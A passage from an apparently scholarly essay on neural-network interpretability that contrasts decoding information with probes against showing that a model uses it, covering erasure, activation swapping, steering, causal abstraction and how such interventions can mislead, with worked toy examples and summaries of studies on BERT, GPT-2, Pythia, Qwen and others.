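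The disagreement is partly about what a definition is for. Maley explicitly sets aside what makes something a representation and asks only what type of representation it is. The question Maley sets aside matters more for judging a network, and Mallory's requirement is the useful one for answering it.

### Why correspondence is cheap

Both accounts rely on structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among vehicles match relations among the things they might stand for. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each fires when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for adjacent locations are strongly connected to each other. In several models of navigation, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

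Correspondences are far too common to determine content on their own. Maley shows how to create one by pairing 0 °C with 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm, then defining a relation in which 12 cm comes before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm. Under that relation, the heights preserve the order of the temperatures. A relation defined in the same way would make the activations for eleven colour words correspond to the players in a football team, in order of age.

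Maley's remedy is to use magnitudes that already have an order, such as height. This excludes invented relations but not coincidental ones. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in hue, and their hues happen to match some relation among objects nearby. Nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron, so the hues don't represent that relation.

Williams sets two conditions for a system to exploit a relation between its vehicles. Later processing must be causally sensitive to that relation, which takes an intervention to establish. The system's success must also depend on how well the relation matches the one in the world. Distances in a frog's brain might affect what the frog does and also match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

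Some evidence of causal sensitivity comes from language models. Williams recounts that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that a model added when it answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same vector in other contexts often turned "China" into "Beijing" or "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This shows that the model's answers depend on a vector addition. Williams also describes a speculative extension in which the model works out the shift from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". The model would then be exploiting a relation between activations.

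The second condition is harder to meet. Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between BERT's activations for colour words and the similarities among the colours themselves. But people also use words for similar colours in similar ways, so BERT may exploit a match with word use, in which case the match with colours is a side effect. Which match explains BERT's success depends on what counts as success for BERT, and Williams looks to its training to decide that.

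Plural number has the same problem. The shift from "album" to "albums" is roughly parallel to the shift for other nouns, which fits at least three relations: from one object to several, from a singular noun to a plural one, and from a word without a final "s" to a word with one. These relations can be told apart using "scissors", a plural noun that can name one object, and "children", a plural without a final "s", but the activations for "album" and "albums" have the same geometry whichever relation the network uses.

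## Testing whether the network uses the decoded information

Suppose a very small network has an activation of two numbers, (n, t). The value of n is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and t is +1 if the text is about cooking and −1 if it is about sport. The network outputs 3n, the log-odds of "are" over "is", so it gives "are" a probability of about 95% after a plural subject and 5% after a singular one.

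A linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads the topic perfectly, and one with weights (1, 0) does the same for the subject's number. But changing t from +1 to −1 has no effect on the output, while changing n from +1 to −1 reverses the choice of verb. This difference comes from the last step, which multiplies n by 3 and t by 0 and doesn't affect either probe's score.

The later layers of a real network are too complicated to check this way. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical measure instead. It compares the information that an activation H carries about a correct answer V with the information that the model's choice Y carries about it:

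η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

If the four combinations of n and t are equally common, η is 0 for topic in the small network and 1 for the number of the subject. But suppose that every text about cooking has a plural subject and every text about sport a singular one. The topic then predicts the verb exactly, so η is 1 for topic too, although t still has no effect on the verb. Telling the two cases apart requires changing t while keeping n the same.

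### Harding's criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out what such a change has to achieve. It gives three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. A successful probe establishes only the first.

For the use criterion, Harding divides the network at the activation under study. The upstream system computes the activation h(s) from the input s, and the downstream system computes the output from h(s). If we study Pythia-70M after its fourth layer, the downstream system consists of the last two layers and the unembedding. The network uses the information about a property Z if its output gets worse when we make h(s) less informative about Z to the downstream system without otherwise changing h(s).

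We know every multiplication the downstream system performs, but this doesn't tell us how it handles plural number or topic, so it is hard to say what is informative to it. Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways the downstream system might read the activation. These probes should predict the property well and be no more complicated than the downstream system could be. If that system is linear, for example, the probes should be linear too. Harding doesn't specify exactly which probes belong in this set, called G here.

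A probe g gives a probability for each value of Z, and the entropy H of these probabilities is low when the probe is confident. An intervention a satisfies the ablation condition if it makes every probe in the set less confident:

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))) for every g in G

In the small network, a probe gives plural a probability of σ(4n), which is 98% for a plural subject. Setting n to 0 lowers this to 50%. It also lowers the network's own probability for "are" from 95% to 50%, so the network uses the information about number. Setting t to 0 likewise moves a topic probe to 50%, but the network's output stays the same. The network therefore doesn't use the information about topic in this task, though another output could depend on t.

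The condition has to cover every plausible probe because an activation can contain the same information twice. Suppose an activation held two copies of n and the score depended only on the second. A researcher whose probe read the first copy could erase it, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use number. Under Harding's condition this test doesn't count, because a probe on the second copy can still decode n with the same confidence.

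The condition is also easy to meet. Reducing n from 1 to 0.9 is enough, although this lowers the probability of "are" only from 95.3% to 93.7%. A researcher who recorded only the most probable verb would miss that effect. Changing n from 1 to −1 doesn't meet the condition, because the probe is then equally confident of the opposite label. Harding has a separate condition for interventions that change the label.

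### Leaving everything else unchanged

A single activation carries information about many properties, so an intervention aimed at one can damage others. In Harding's example, BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". A researcher tries to erase the information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and the two forms become about equally likely. But if the intervention also damaged the information about which noun is the verb's subject, that damage could explain the result.

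Harding therefore adds a control condition. For every other property Y, and every plausible probe g_Y for it,

KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

so the probes for other properties should give nearly the same probabilities as before. Nobody can check every property. Harding suggests checking those that appear in rival explanations of the behaviour, keeping the change to the activation small, and comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. How well an experiment meets the conditions is then a matter of degree, and so is whether the activation counts as a representation, which Harding regards as an advantage. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents.

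*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods and found that all of them involved a tradeoff between changing the intended property completely and leaving other properties alone. Methods that changed a property's value were more complete and more reliable than methods that removed the property. The most reliable methods also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour, which is a reason to distrust a null result from a weak intervention. A positive result can also mislead, because some interventions create an effect that the network's normal activations don't have.

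### Erasing a direction

To erase a property, a researcher first trains a linear probe with weights θ and then removes the part of each activation that lies along θ:

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Now θ · h′ is 0 for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. Another probe might still decode the property along a different direction, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative null-space projection. The network then continues its computation from the altered activation.

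If performance falls much further than it does after the removal of equally many random directions, the network relied on something in the directions that the probes found. If performance doesn't fall, the network didn't need the linear encoding at that place. It may still have used the property, because a later layer may read a nonlinear encoding or make up for the loss. Harding points out that nonlinear probes can still succeed after this procedure, so it doesn't meet the ablation condition if a nonlinear reading is plausible. It doesn't guarantee the control condition either. For a probe with weights φ for some other property,

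φ · h′ = φ · h − (θ · h)(φ · θ) / ‖θ‖²

and the last term is usually not zero unless φ and θ are perpendicular.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to BERT's last layer. They erased one property at a time and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right in 94% of cases.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after erasing it (%) | Words right after erasing as many random directions (%) |
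|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase in 85.1% of cases, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information did not lower the network's accuracy, but erasing information about the twelve parts of speech lowered it by 32 percentage points, far more than erasing the random directions did. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the harm done by erasure, though they compared only six properties.

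The drop from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the step that predicts the word. This restored performance fully for the twelve parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had probably removed other information too.

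The result for phrases comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, whereas in training it predicts hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly in the task it was trained for. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers might already have used this information, which erasing it at the last layer can't show.

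Lasri and colleagues used the same procedure two years later to erase grammatical number. Erasing it at the blank for the verb hurt performance only after the ninth layer, by which point erasing it at the noun no longer mattered. This timing is consistent with number information moving from the noun to the verb. To find the route, they blocked attention from the blank to the noun, which lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Blocking attention from every word to the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words in the sentence.

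They also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together, and it decoded the number of both almost perfectly. But erasing the nouns' directions at the blank barely affected the choice of verb, and erasing the verbs' directions at the noun also had little effect. BERT evidently used different directions in the two places, so the joint probe's success did not show that it had one general plural direction.

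### Swapping activations

Another method takes the replacement activation from a second input. A researcher runs Pythia-70M on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores the activation at "cabinet" after the fourth layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", replaces the activation at the same position and layer with the stored one, and runs the last two layers. If "are" becomes more likely, the stored activation carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the verb.

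This doesn't show that the probe found the right direction, because the swap replaces all 512 numbers. To test a direction v of length one, the researcher can swap only the part of the activation along it:

h_A′ = h_A + (v · h_B − v · h_A) v

Here A is the text under study, and B is the text that supplies the new value. In the small network, swapping n between a plural and a singular text changes the verb's number, and swapping t has no effect.

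A swap can also involve only part of an activation. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) exchanges the output of one attention head at a time between prompts that differ in their subject pronoun. The resulting maps of which heads matter for the verb can be compared across languages.

The choice of measure also matters. Solinsky and Pakhomov designed their measure for Pythia-70M to count changes in verb number and penalise other changes. Changing only the number should raise the probability of "shoot" relative to "shoots" without shifting the model's prediction to a different verb. A swap that only made both forms improbable would be evidence that it had disrupted the model.

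Swaps work well for grammatical number because it is easy to write two sentences that differ in little else. Harding notes that such pairs are much harder to find for most properties. The method also assumes that the network correctly represented the input the researcher copies from. If Pythia-70M had treated "keys" as singular in the first run, the researcher would copy that mistake into the second.

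Swaps can show that a network uses a state for one output and perhaps not for another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied a model that reasons in writing before it answers, mentioning several candidate answers as it does so. Swapping in a state from a mention of a different candidate often changed which candidate the model named next, while a state from another mention of the same candidate left the name unchanged 98.2% of the time. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The test was exploratory and had no preset threshold for how small an effect would count as none, so it doesn't prove that the final answer is independent of the state. But a probe that predicts the final answer from such a state could be detecting the name that is about to appear.

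### Adding a direction

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

If adding the plural direction makes "are" more likely, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, then later computation responds to that direction in particular. At the final activation we can calculate the effect from the unembedding, but at earlier layers we have to run the network.

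Steering and erasure can give different results. Suppose the small network had two copies of the subject's number, n₁ and n₂, and a score of 1.5n₁ + 1.5n₂. For a plural subject, erasing n₁ still leaves "are" with a probability of 82%. Adding −4 to n₁ changes it from 1 to −3, a value that never occurs naturally, and lowers the score to −3, which reverses the verb. Steering shows that the network responds to n₁, while erasure shows that it can produce the right verb without n₁.

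Researchers can limit side effects by choosing when to steer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes a procedure for switching verbs between singular and plural while a model generates text. Before each token, the procedure adds up the probabilities the model gives to "is", "are", "was" and "were". If the total is low, it leaves the activation alone, since there is probably no verb to change.

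Zhou (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studies verb bias, a property that comes in degrees. Verb bias is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, as with "gave the girl a book" and "gave a book to the girl". Zhou finds a direction for this property and moves activations along it to chosen values, which shifted the model's preference between structures as expected. A signal of how surprising earlier structures had been could also be decoded from the same vectors. This signal could in principle drive learning from the prompt, but interventions on it gave no evidence that the model used it in producing later text.

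### Recent cases where decoding and use come apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model replied "True" or "False" to factual statements, under an instruction to answer incorrectly. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly at the twentieth layer.

They then broke the activation down with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i, the score of a probe with weights w is approximately

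w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give between two and three.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements with 16 features removed, and for 27% with 54. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't simply broken it. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller. Removing the shared features changed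 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of the model's answers, so the model did use the direction, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Searching for the important features by their angle to the probe failed; this method ignores how active each feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers. A probe can therefore help to locate what a model uses if researchers consider the activations as well as the probe's weights. These results come from one layer of one model.

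Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using hierarchies of places (such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia), people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They derived a vector for each parent category, then decoded an item's parent by finding the vector with the largest dot product with the item's activation.

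To test use, they subtracted the vector for the real parent c and added the vector for another parent c′, at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_c′ − v_c)

For the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted France and added Germany. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The following figures are for two of the five domains.

| Model | Organisms, parent decoded (%) | Organisms, parent changed (%) | People, parent decoded (%) | People, parent changed (%) |
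|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 65 | 92 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 53 | 88 | 64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81 | 35 | 92 | 46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 12 | 85 | 25 |

For organisms, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same decoding accuracy, but the intervention succeeded about a third as often in the 14B model. The success rate also varied by domain. For research topics, it did not exceed 19% in any model, although decoding accuracy was between 53% and 69%. Vectors derived from one domain often decoded parents in another but had much less effect on the answers there.

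The 12% for Qwen3 14B is evidence that these vectors gave poor control over whatever produced the model's answers. It doesn't mean that the model ignores what kind of organism something is. Sakata and colleagues included only items that the model had already placed correctly in a multiple-choice test, so it must have had some way of getting the answer. The information may have been spread over other directions, or the model may have combined it in a nonlinear way.

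Where the interventions worked, they sometimes also affected answers related to the one they were designed to change. For example, Sakata and colleagues changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco. When they then asked for the city's region and continent, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across comparable cases in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed in 30%, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. However, these rates don't show that the model derived the region from the country.

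### A direction that both decodes and controls

Decoding and use match much more closely for the language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav found the main directions in which activations varied and picked the one that best separated sentences in two languages. An activation's position along this axis indicates its language, so the axis is a simple linear decoder.

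Adding the axis to the activations changed the language of the output in every model family. In one test on Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English lowered the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for a random vector. Hao and Linzen found a similar effect for grammatical number in BERT, where moving activations across the singular–plural boundary reversed most verb choices.

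Srivastav also checked how much else the steering changed, which is a rough test of Harding's control condition. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format. Accuracy among the valid answers was 92.5%, so the model still seems to have been able to understand the questions. Under strong steering, the model always reasoned in Chinese but gave no valid answers.

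Erasing the axis had a more limited effect. Without intervention, 89% of the characters in the model's replies to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Erasing the axis in an early or middle layer barely changed this, but erasing it in the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the axis is causally useful but not strictly necessary, since the model probably also represents language in other ways.

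The replies in this test mostly switched to English, although the erasure did not specify English. Similarly, in the truth probe test, when Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. In the small network, setting n to 0 makes the two verbs equally likely, but a real network may have a default output that it produces when a researcher erases a property. The direction of the change then depends partly on that default and may reveal little about what the erased state normally contributed.

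## How an intervention can suggest use where there is none

Take again the small network with activation (n, t) and output 3n, which never reads the topic t. Suppose that topic and number now agree in 90% of texts on each topic, so that most texts about cooking have plural subjects and most texts about sport have singular ones. A researcher who doesn't know the formula looks for a topic direction by subtracting the average activation for sport from the average for cooking. The average of n is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for cooking and −0.8 for sport, so the difference is

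(0.8, 1) − (−0.8, −1) = (1.6, 2)

Adding this vector to an activation with n = −1 raises n to 0.6 and the output from −3 to +1.8, so the probability of "are" rises from 5% to 86%. The verb flips only because the vector also contains grammatical number, but the result makes it look as if the network uses the topic to choose the verb.

The researcher can detect this by comparing only texts with singular subjects. The difference between the topics is then (0, 2), and adding it leaves the output at −3. The researcher can also swap whole activations. Replacing the activation of a singular text about sport, (−1, −1), with that of a singular text about cooking, (−1, 1), leaves the output at −3, but swapping only the part along (1.6, 2) raises it to −0.07. When swapping part of an activation has a larger effect than swapping all of it, the researcher cannot infer from that effect that the network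 uses the concept.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar case, in which a language model is given an extra neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Someone could then change the verb's number by taking a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction, and swapping in the value from a sentence whose subject has the other gender. The model would seem to follow a rule that gives "the man is" and "the woman are". The researchers also found such spurious features in real models, using only linear methods, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

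### Erasing the wrong features

Erasure can fail in a similar way, because the probe that guides it may pick up a correlated property. Suppose that t is ±2 in texts with a clear topic and ±1 in borderline ones, and that topic and number disagree only in some of the clear texts. The topic can still be read perfectly from t alone. But a probe trained to keep the two topics as far as possible from its boundary will also use number, because doing so increases the borderline texts' distance from the boundary from 1 to 1.34. Its weights will be proportional to (1, 2).

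A clear cooking text with a plural subject has the activation (1, 2), so erasing the direction (1, 2) moves it to (0, 0). The probability of "are" then falls from 95% to 50%, although the network never used the topic. Some information about the topic also remains after the erasure, because clear cooking texts with singular subjects end up at (−1.6, 0.8) and no text about sport does.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a probe will use correlated features whenever they help with the cases nearest the boundary, even if the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They also trained classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so the classifiers couldn't learn to use it and erasing it should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another,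 and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Repeated erasure reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation between the concept and the label that they tried, except zero. Two classifiers of tweets fell below 60% accuracy when the concept and the label were correlated.

Elazar and colleagues would have read these drops as evidence that the network uses the concept. Their control, which erases the same number of random directions, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because erasing random directions is unlikely to damage the correlated features as much. Stopping the erasure early doesn't solve the problem either. On artificial sentences, Kumar and colleagues found that a partial erasure made a classifier depend on a concept it had not used before.

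They recommend first trying any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the concept. They also suggest measuring accuracy on the minority of cases where concept and label disagree, and comparing it with the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the concept:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean classifier|

A high score suggests that the classifier relies on the correlation. In the small network, the corresponding cases are singular texts about cooking and plural texts about sport.

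### Activating a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the hidden units' component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from the input 5. This leaves the third unit unchanged. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the third unit's value instead. This happens because the first unit differs between the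 two inputs, and the intervention uses that difference to change the second unit, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, using sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", and earlier work suggested that the model keeps track of which name came first. They looked for a direction carrying this information with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces a desired output. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The figures are the percentages by which each swap reduced the log-odds of the correct name, so at 100% the two names are equally likely on average.

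| What they swapped | Hidden units of the layer-8 sublayer (%) | Activation after layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Everything at that place | −8 | 123.6 |

The direction in the hidden units failed both checks. It lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and swapping all the hidden units slightly helped the correct answer. The direction in the activation after the layer passed both. The ignored part of the hidden units is the part that the sublayer's output weights map to zero. For the activation, the ignored part is only approximated, as the part that three attention heads known to use the information don't read.

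Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that removing the ignored part also weakens the good direction in the three-unit network, (0, 0, 1), to 20% of its effect, provided the remaining vector stays shorter than length one. Rescaling that vector to the usual length of one restores the full effect, but the same is true for what remains of the bad direction. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues concede that its labels are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the directions' roles.

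Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that the swap in GPT-2's hidden units changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they call a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components may share a task, so a component that consistently shifts the log-odds halfway still matters. The −8% is stronger evidence. It could mean that the sublayer contains two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the sublayer's weights with random numbers.

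Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes to an activation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the change add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the effect of the real change in input. An unusually strong effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the network uses the direction.

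### Steering vectors are not unique

Different steering vectors can produce the same output. In the small network, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) both raise the output by 3. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this to small changes at any layer. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores, then

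J(v + v₀) = Jv whenever J v₀ = 0

so v and v + v₀ steer equally well, and if there is one such v₀ there are infinitely many. The proof doesn't show that a real network has one. J depends on the text, and v₀ has to be ignored after every text. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that all later components of GPT-2 Small ignored after layer 8, and found none. Real steering vectors may therefore be only approximately interchangeable.

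Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed the scores of the generated text. The average difference was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, but in a further test across different kinds of prompt it averaged 0.35 and reached 0.63. The perpendicular vectors alone produced 95.6% to 101.5% of the original effect.

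This last result is suspicious. The proof can't explain it, because a vector that later layers ignore should do nothing on its own. If text steered with a random vector scores as polite as text steered with a politeness vector, the score probably doesn't distinguish between the two. Venkatesh and Kurapath scored the text by counting marker words and similar features, and they report that many scores were near the maximum. Their comparison of next-token predictions is more informative. The perpendicular addition left the most probable token unchanged in 81% to 96% of cases, but it still changed the token scores by 49% to 90% as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one did.

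The mathematical point holds even if these experiments exaggerate it. Successful steering shows that a vector has some component that later layers respond to, but not that the network's own activations vary along that vector. To find that out, a researcher has to look at the activations ordinary texts produce.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. To test this, they use a method called causal abstraction, in which they pair each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network's activations and check whether swapping that part has the same effect as swapping the variable. The part can be a set of neurons, or it can be a part of the activation after an invertible function, called the alignment map, has recoded it. In the second case, the function's inverse converts the result back into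 an activation after the swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any invertible function, any network can be aligned with any algorithm under five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
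- The steps of the algorithm can be arranged to match the order of the layers.
- The network gives the correct answers to the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can in effect look up the algorithm's output after a swap and return an activation that produces that output. The swap therefore always succeeds, whatever method the network itself uses.

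In practice, the maps worked even without the last assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested maps on Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, using the task with two names. A nonlinear map almost perfectly aligned models with random weights to an algorithm for the task, even though these models can't do the task. Linear maps gave almost perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and during training their alignment roughly tracked the model's performance.

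It is unsettled whether the restriction to linear maps reflects how networks work or only the researcher's choice. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify their inclination to favour it. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, so allowing only linear maps would miss what they do. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case, as of 2025, of researchers finding a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weak support for linearity, since most of the searches used linear methods.

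The restriction to linear maps is best seen as a choice, but success under it can still be a finding, because a linear map could have failed on the trained model and mostly did fail on the untrained ones. One reason for the choice is that each sublayer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. Linear maps can still find spurious features, as the topic direction (1.6, 2) shows, so other controls are still needed.

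### What the controls can catch

Testing on held-out inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when they tested it on names absent from its training. Wu and colleagues likewise object that Makelov and colleagues trained some directions for factual recall on a single pair of facts. But the direction in GPT-2's hidden units had its effect on new names and sentence patterns, so success on held-out inputs doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. Held-out testing also doesn't expose the topic direction in the small network if the new texts have the same 90% correlation.

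Adding random directions shows how much any disturbance of the same size would change the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the length of each added vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, so that researchers can compare models of different sizes. It requires that the concept's direction favour the target over a control concept, that the control's direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. In a large network, a topic direction that also contains grammatical number would change the verb much more than random directions would, so comparing it with them can't replace separating topic from number.

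*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the normal range of activations, which later layers ignore, from departures that activate hidden pathways. Checking each coordinate separately can miss a departure. For example, adding (1.6, 2) to (−1, −1) gives (0.6, 1). Both values lie between the usual extremes, but the network may not normally produce them together.

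Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such checks by planting pathways in four language models, each pathway inactive on all of the model's normal test prompts. They scored each check on how well it ranked intervention successes that depended on a planted pathway above genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two standard measures of distance from normal activations scored below chance, at 0.21 to 0.46, on a task about pronouns. A better check limits the later neurons to values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range.

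In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen trained a direction in Qwen2.5-7B while excluding the places where the genuine signal was most likely to be, the share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement. Detectable hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary use, but a search that can't use the normal route may find them.

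Agreement between methods helps only if the methods would fail for different reasons. Steering and erasure that use the same contaminated probe can agree and both be wrong. In the small network, a difference of averages suggests that topic matters, but a swap between texts that differ only in topic has no effect. This disagreement is informative because the swap doesn't depend on the correlation.

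Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Pythia-70M and swaps activations along it between new sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The verb changes number, swaps along random directions have little effect, swapping the whole activation has at least as large an effect, and later neurons stay within their normal patterns. This is good evidence that, in sentences like these, the choice of verb depends on a difference in activation that a change in the subject normally produces. But if every plural subject in the test ended in "s", that difference might still reflect spelling rather than grammatical number.

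## Deciding what a used state stands for

Sentences about "the children" and "the bus" can show whether the state that controls the verb just follows a final "s". But suppose the state takes its plural value after every plural subject and also after "The bus". We could say that it stands for a plural subject and misrepresents the bus, or that it stands for a subject that is either plural or "bus" and is always accurate. Its causes and effects are the same on both readings, so neither a probe nor an intervention can show which is correct.

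*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that dogs usually cause but that a horse can cause in poor light. A theory of content has to explain why this state stands for dogs and not for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The most developed answers appeal to what the state is supposed to do.

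### Functions and consumers

Ruth Millikan developed one account of what a state stands for in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and *Biosemantics* (1989). Her account relies on the idea of a proper function, which an item can have without performing. For example, sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although very few do.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways an item can have a proper function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because it is a copy of earlier hearts that pumped blood, and it exists partly because they did. Other items have derived functions, which come from the device that produces them. An activation's function has to be derived, because the network computes a new activation for every text, and the activation for a sentence nobody has written before isn't a copy of anything. If training shaped the network's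 weights to produce activations that do a certain job, the new activation has that job too.

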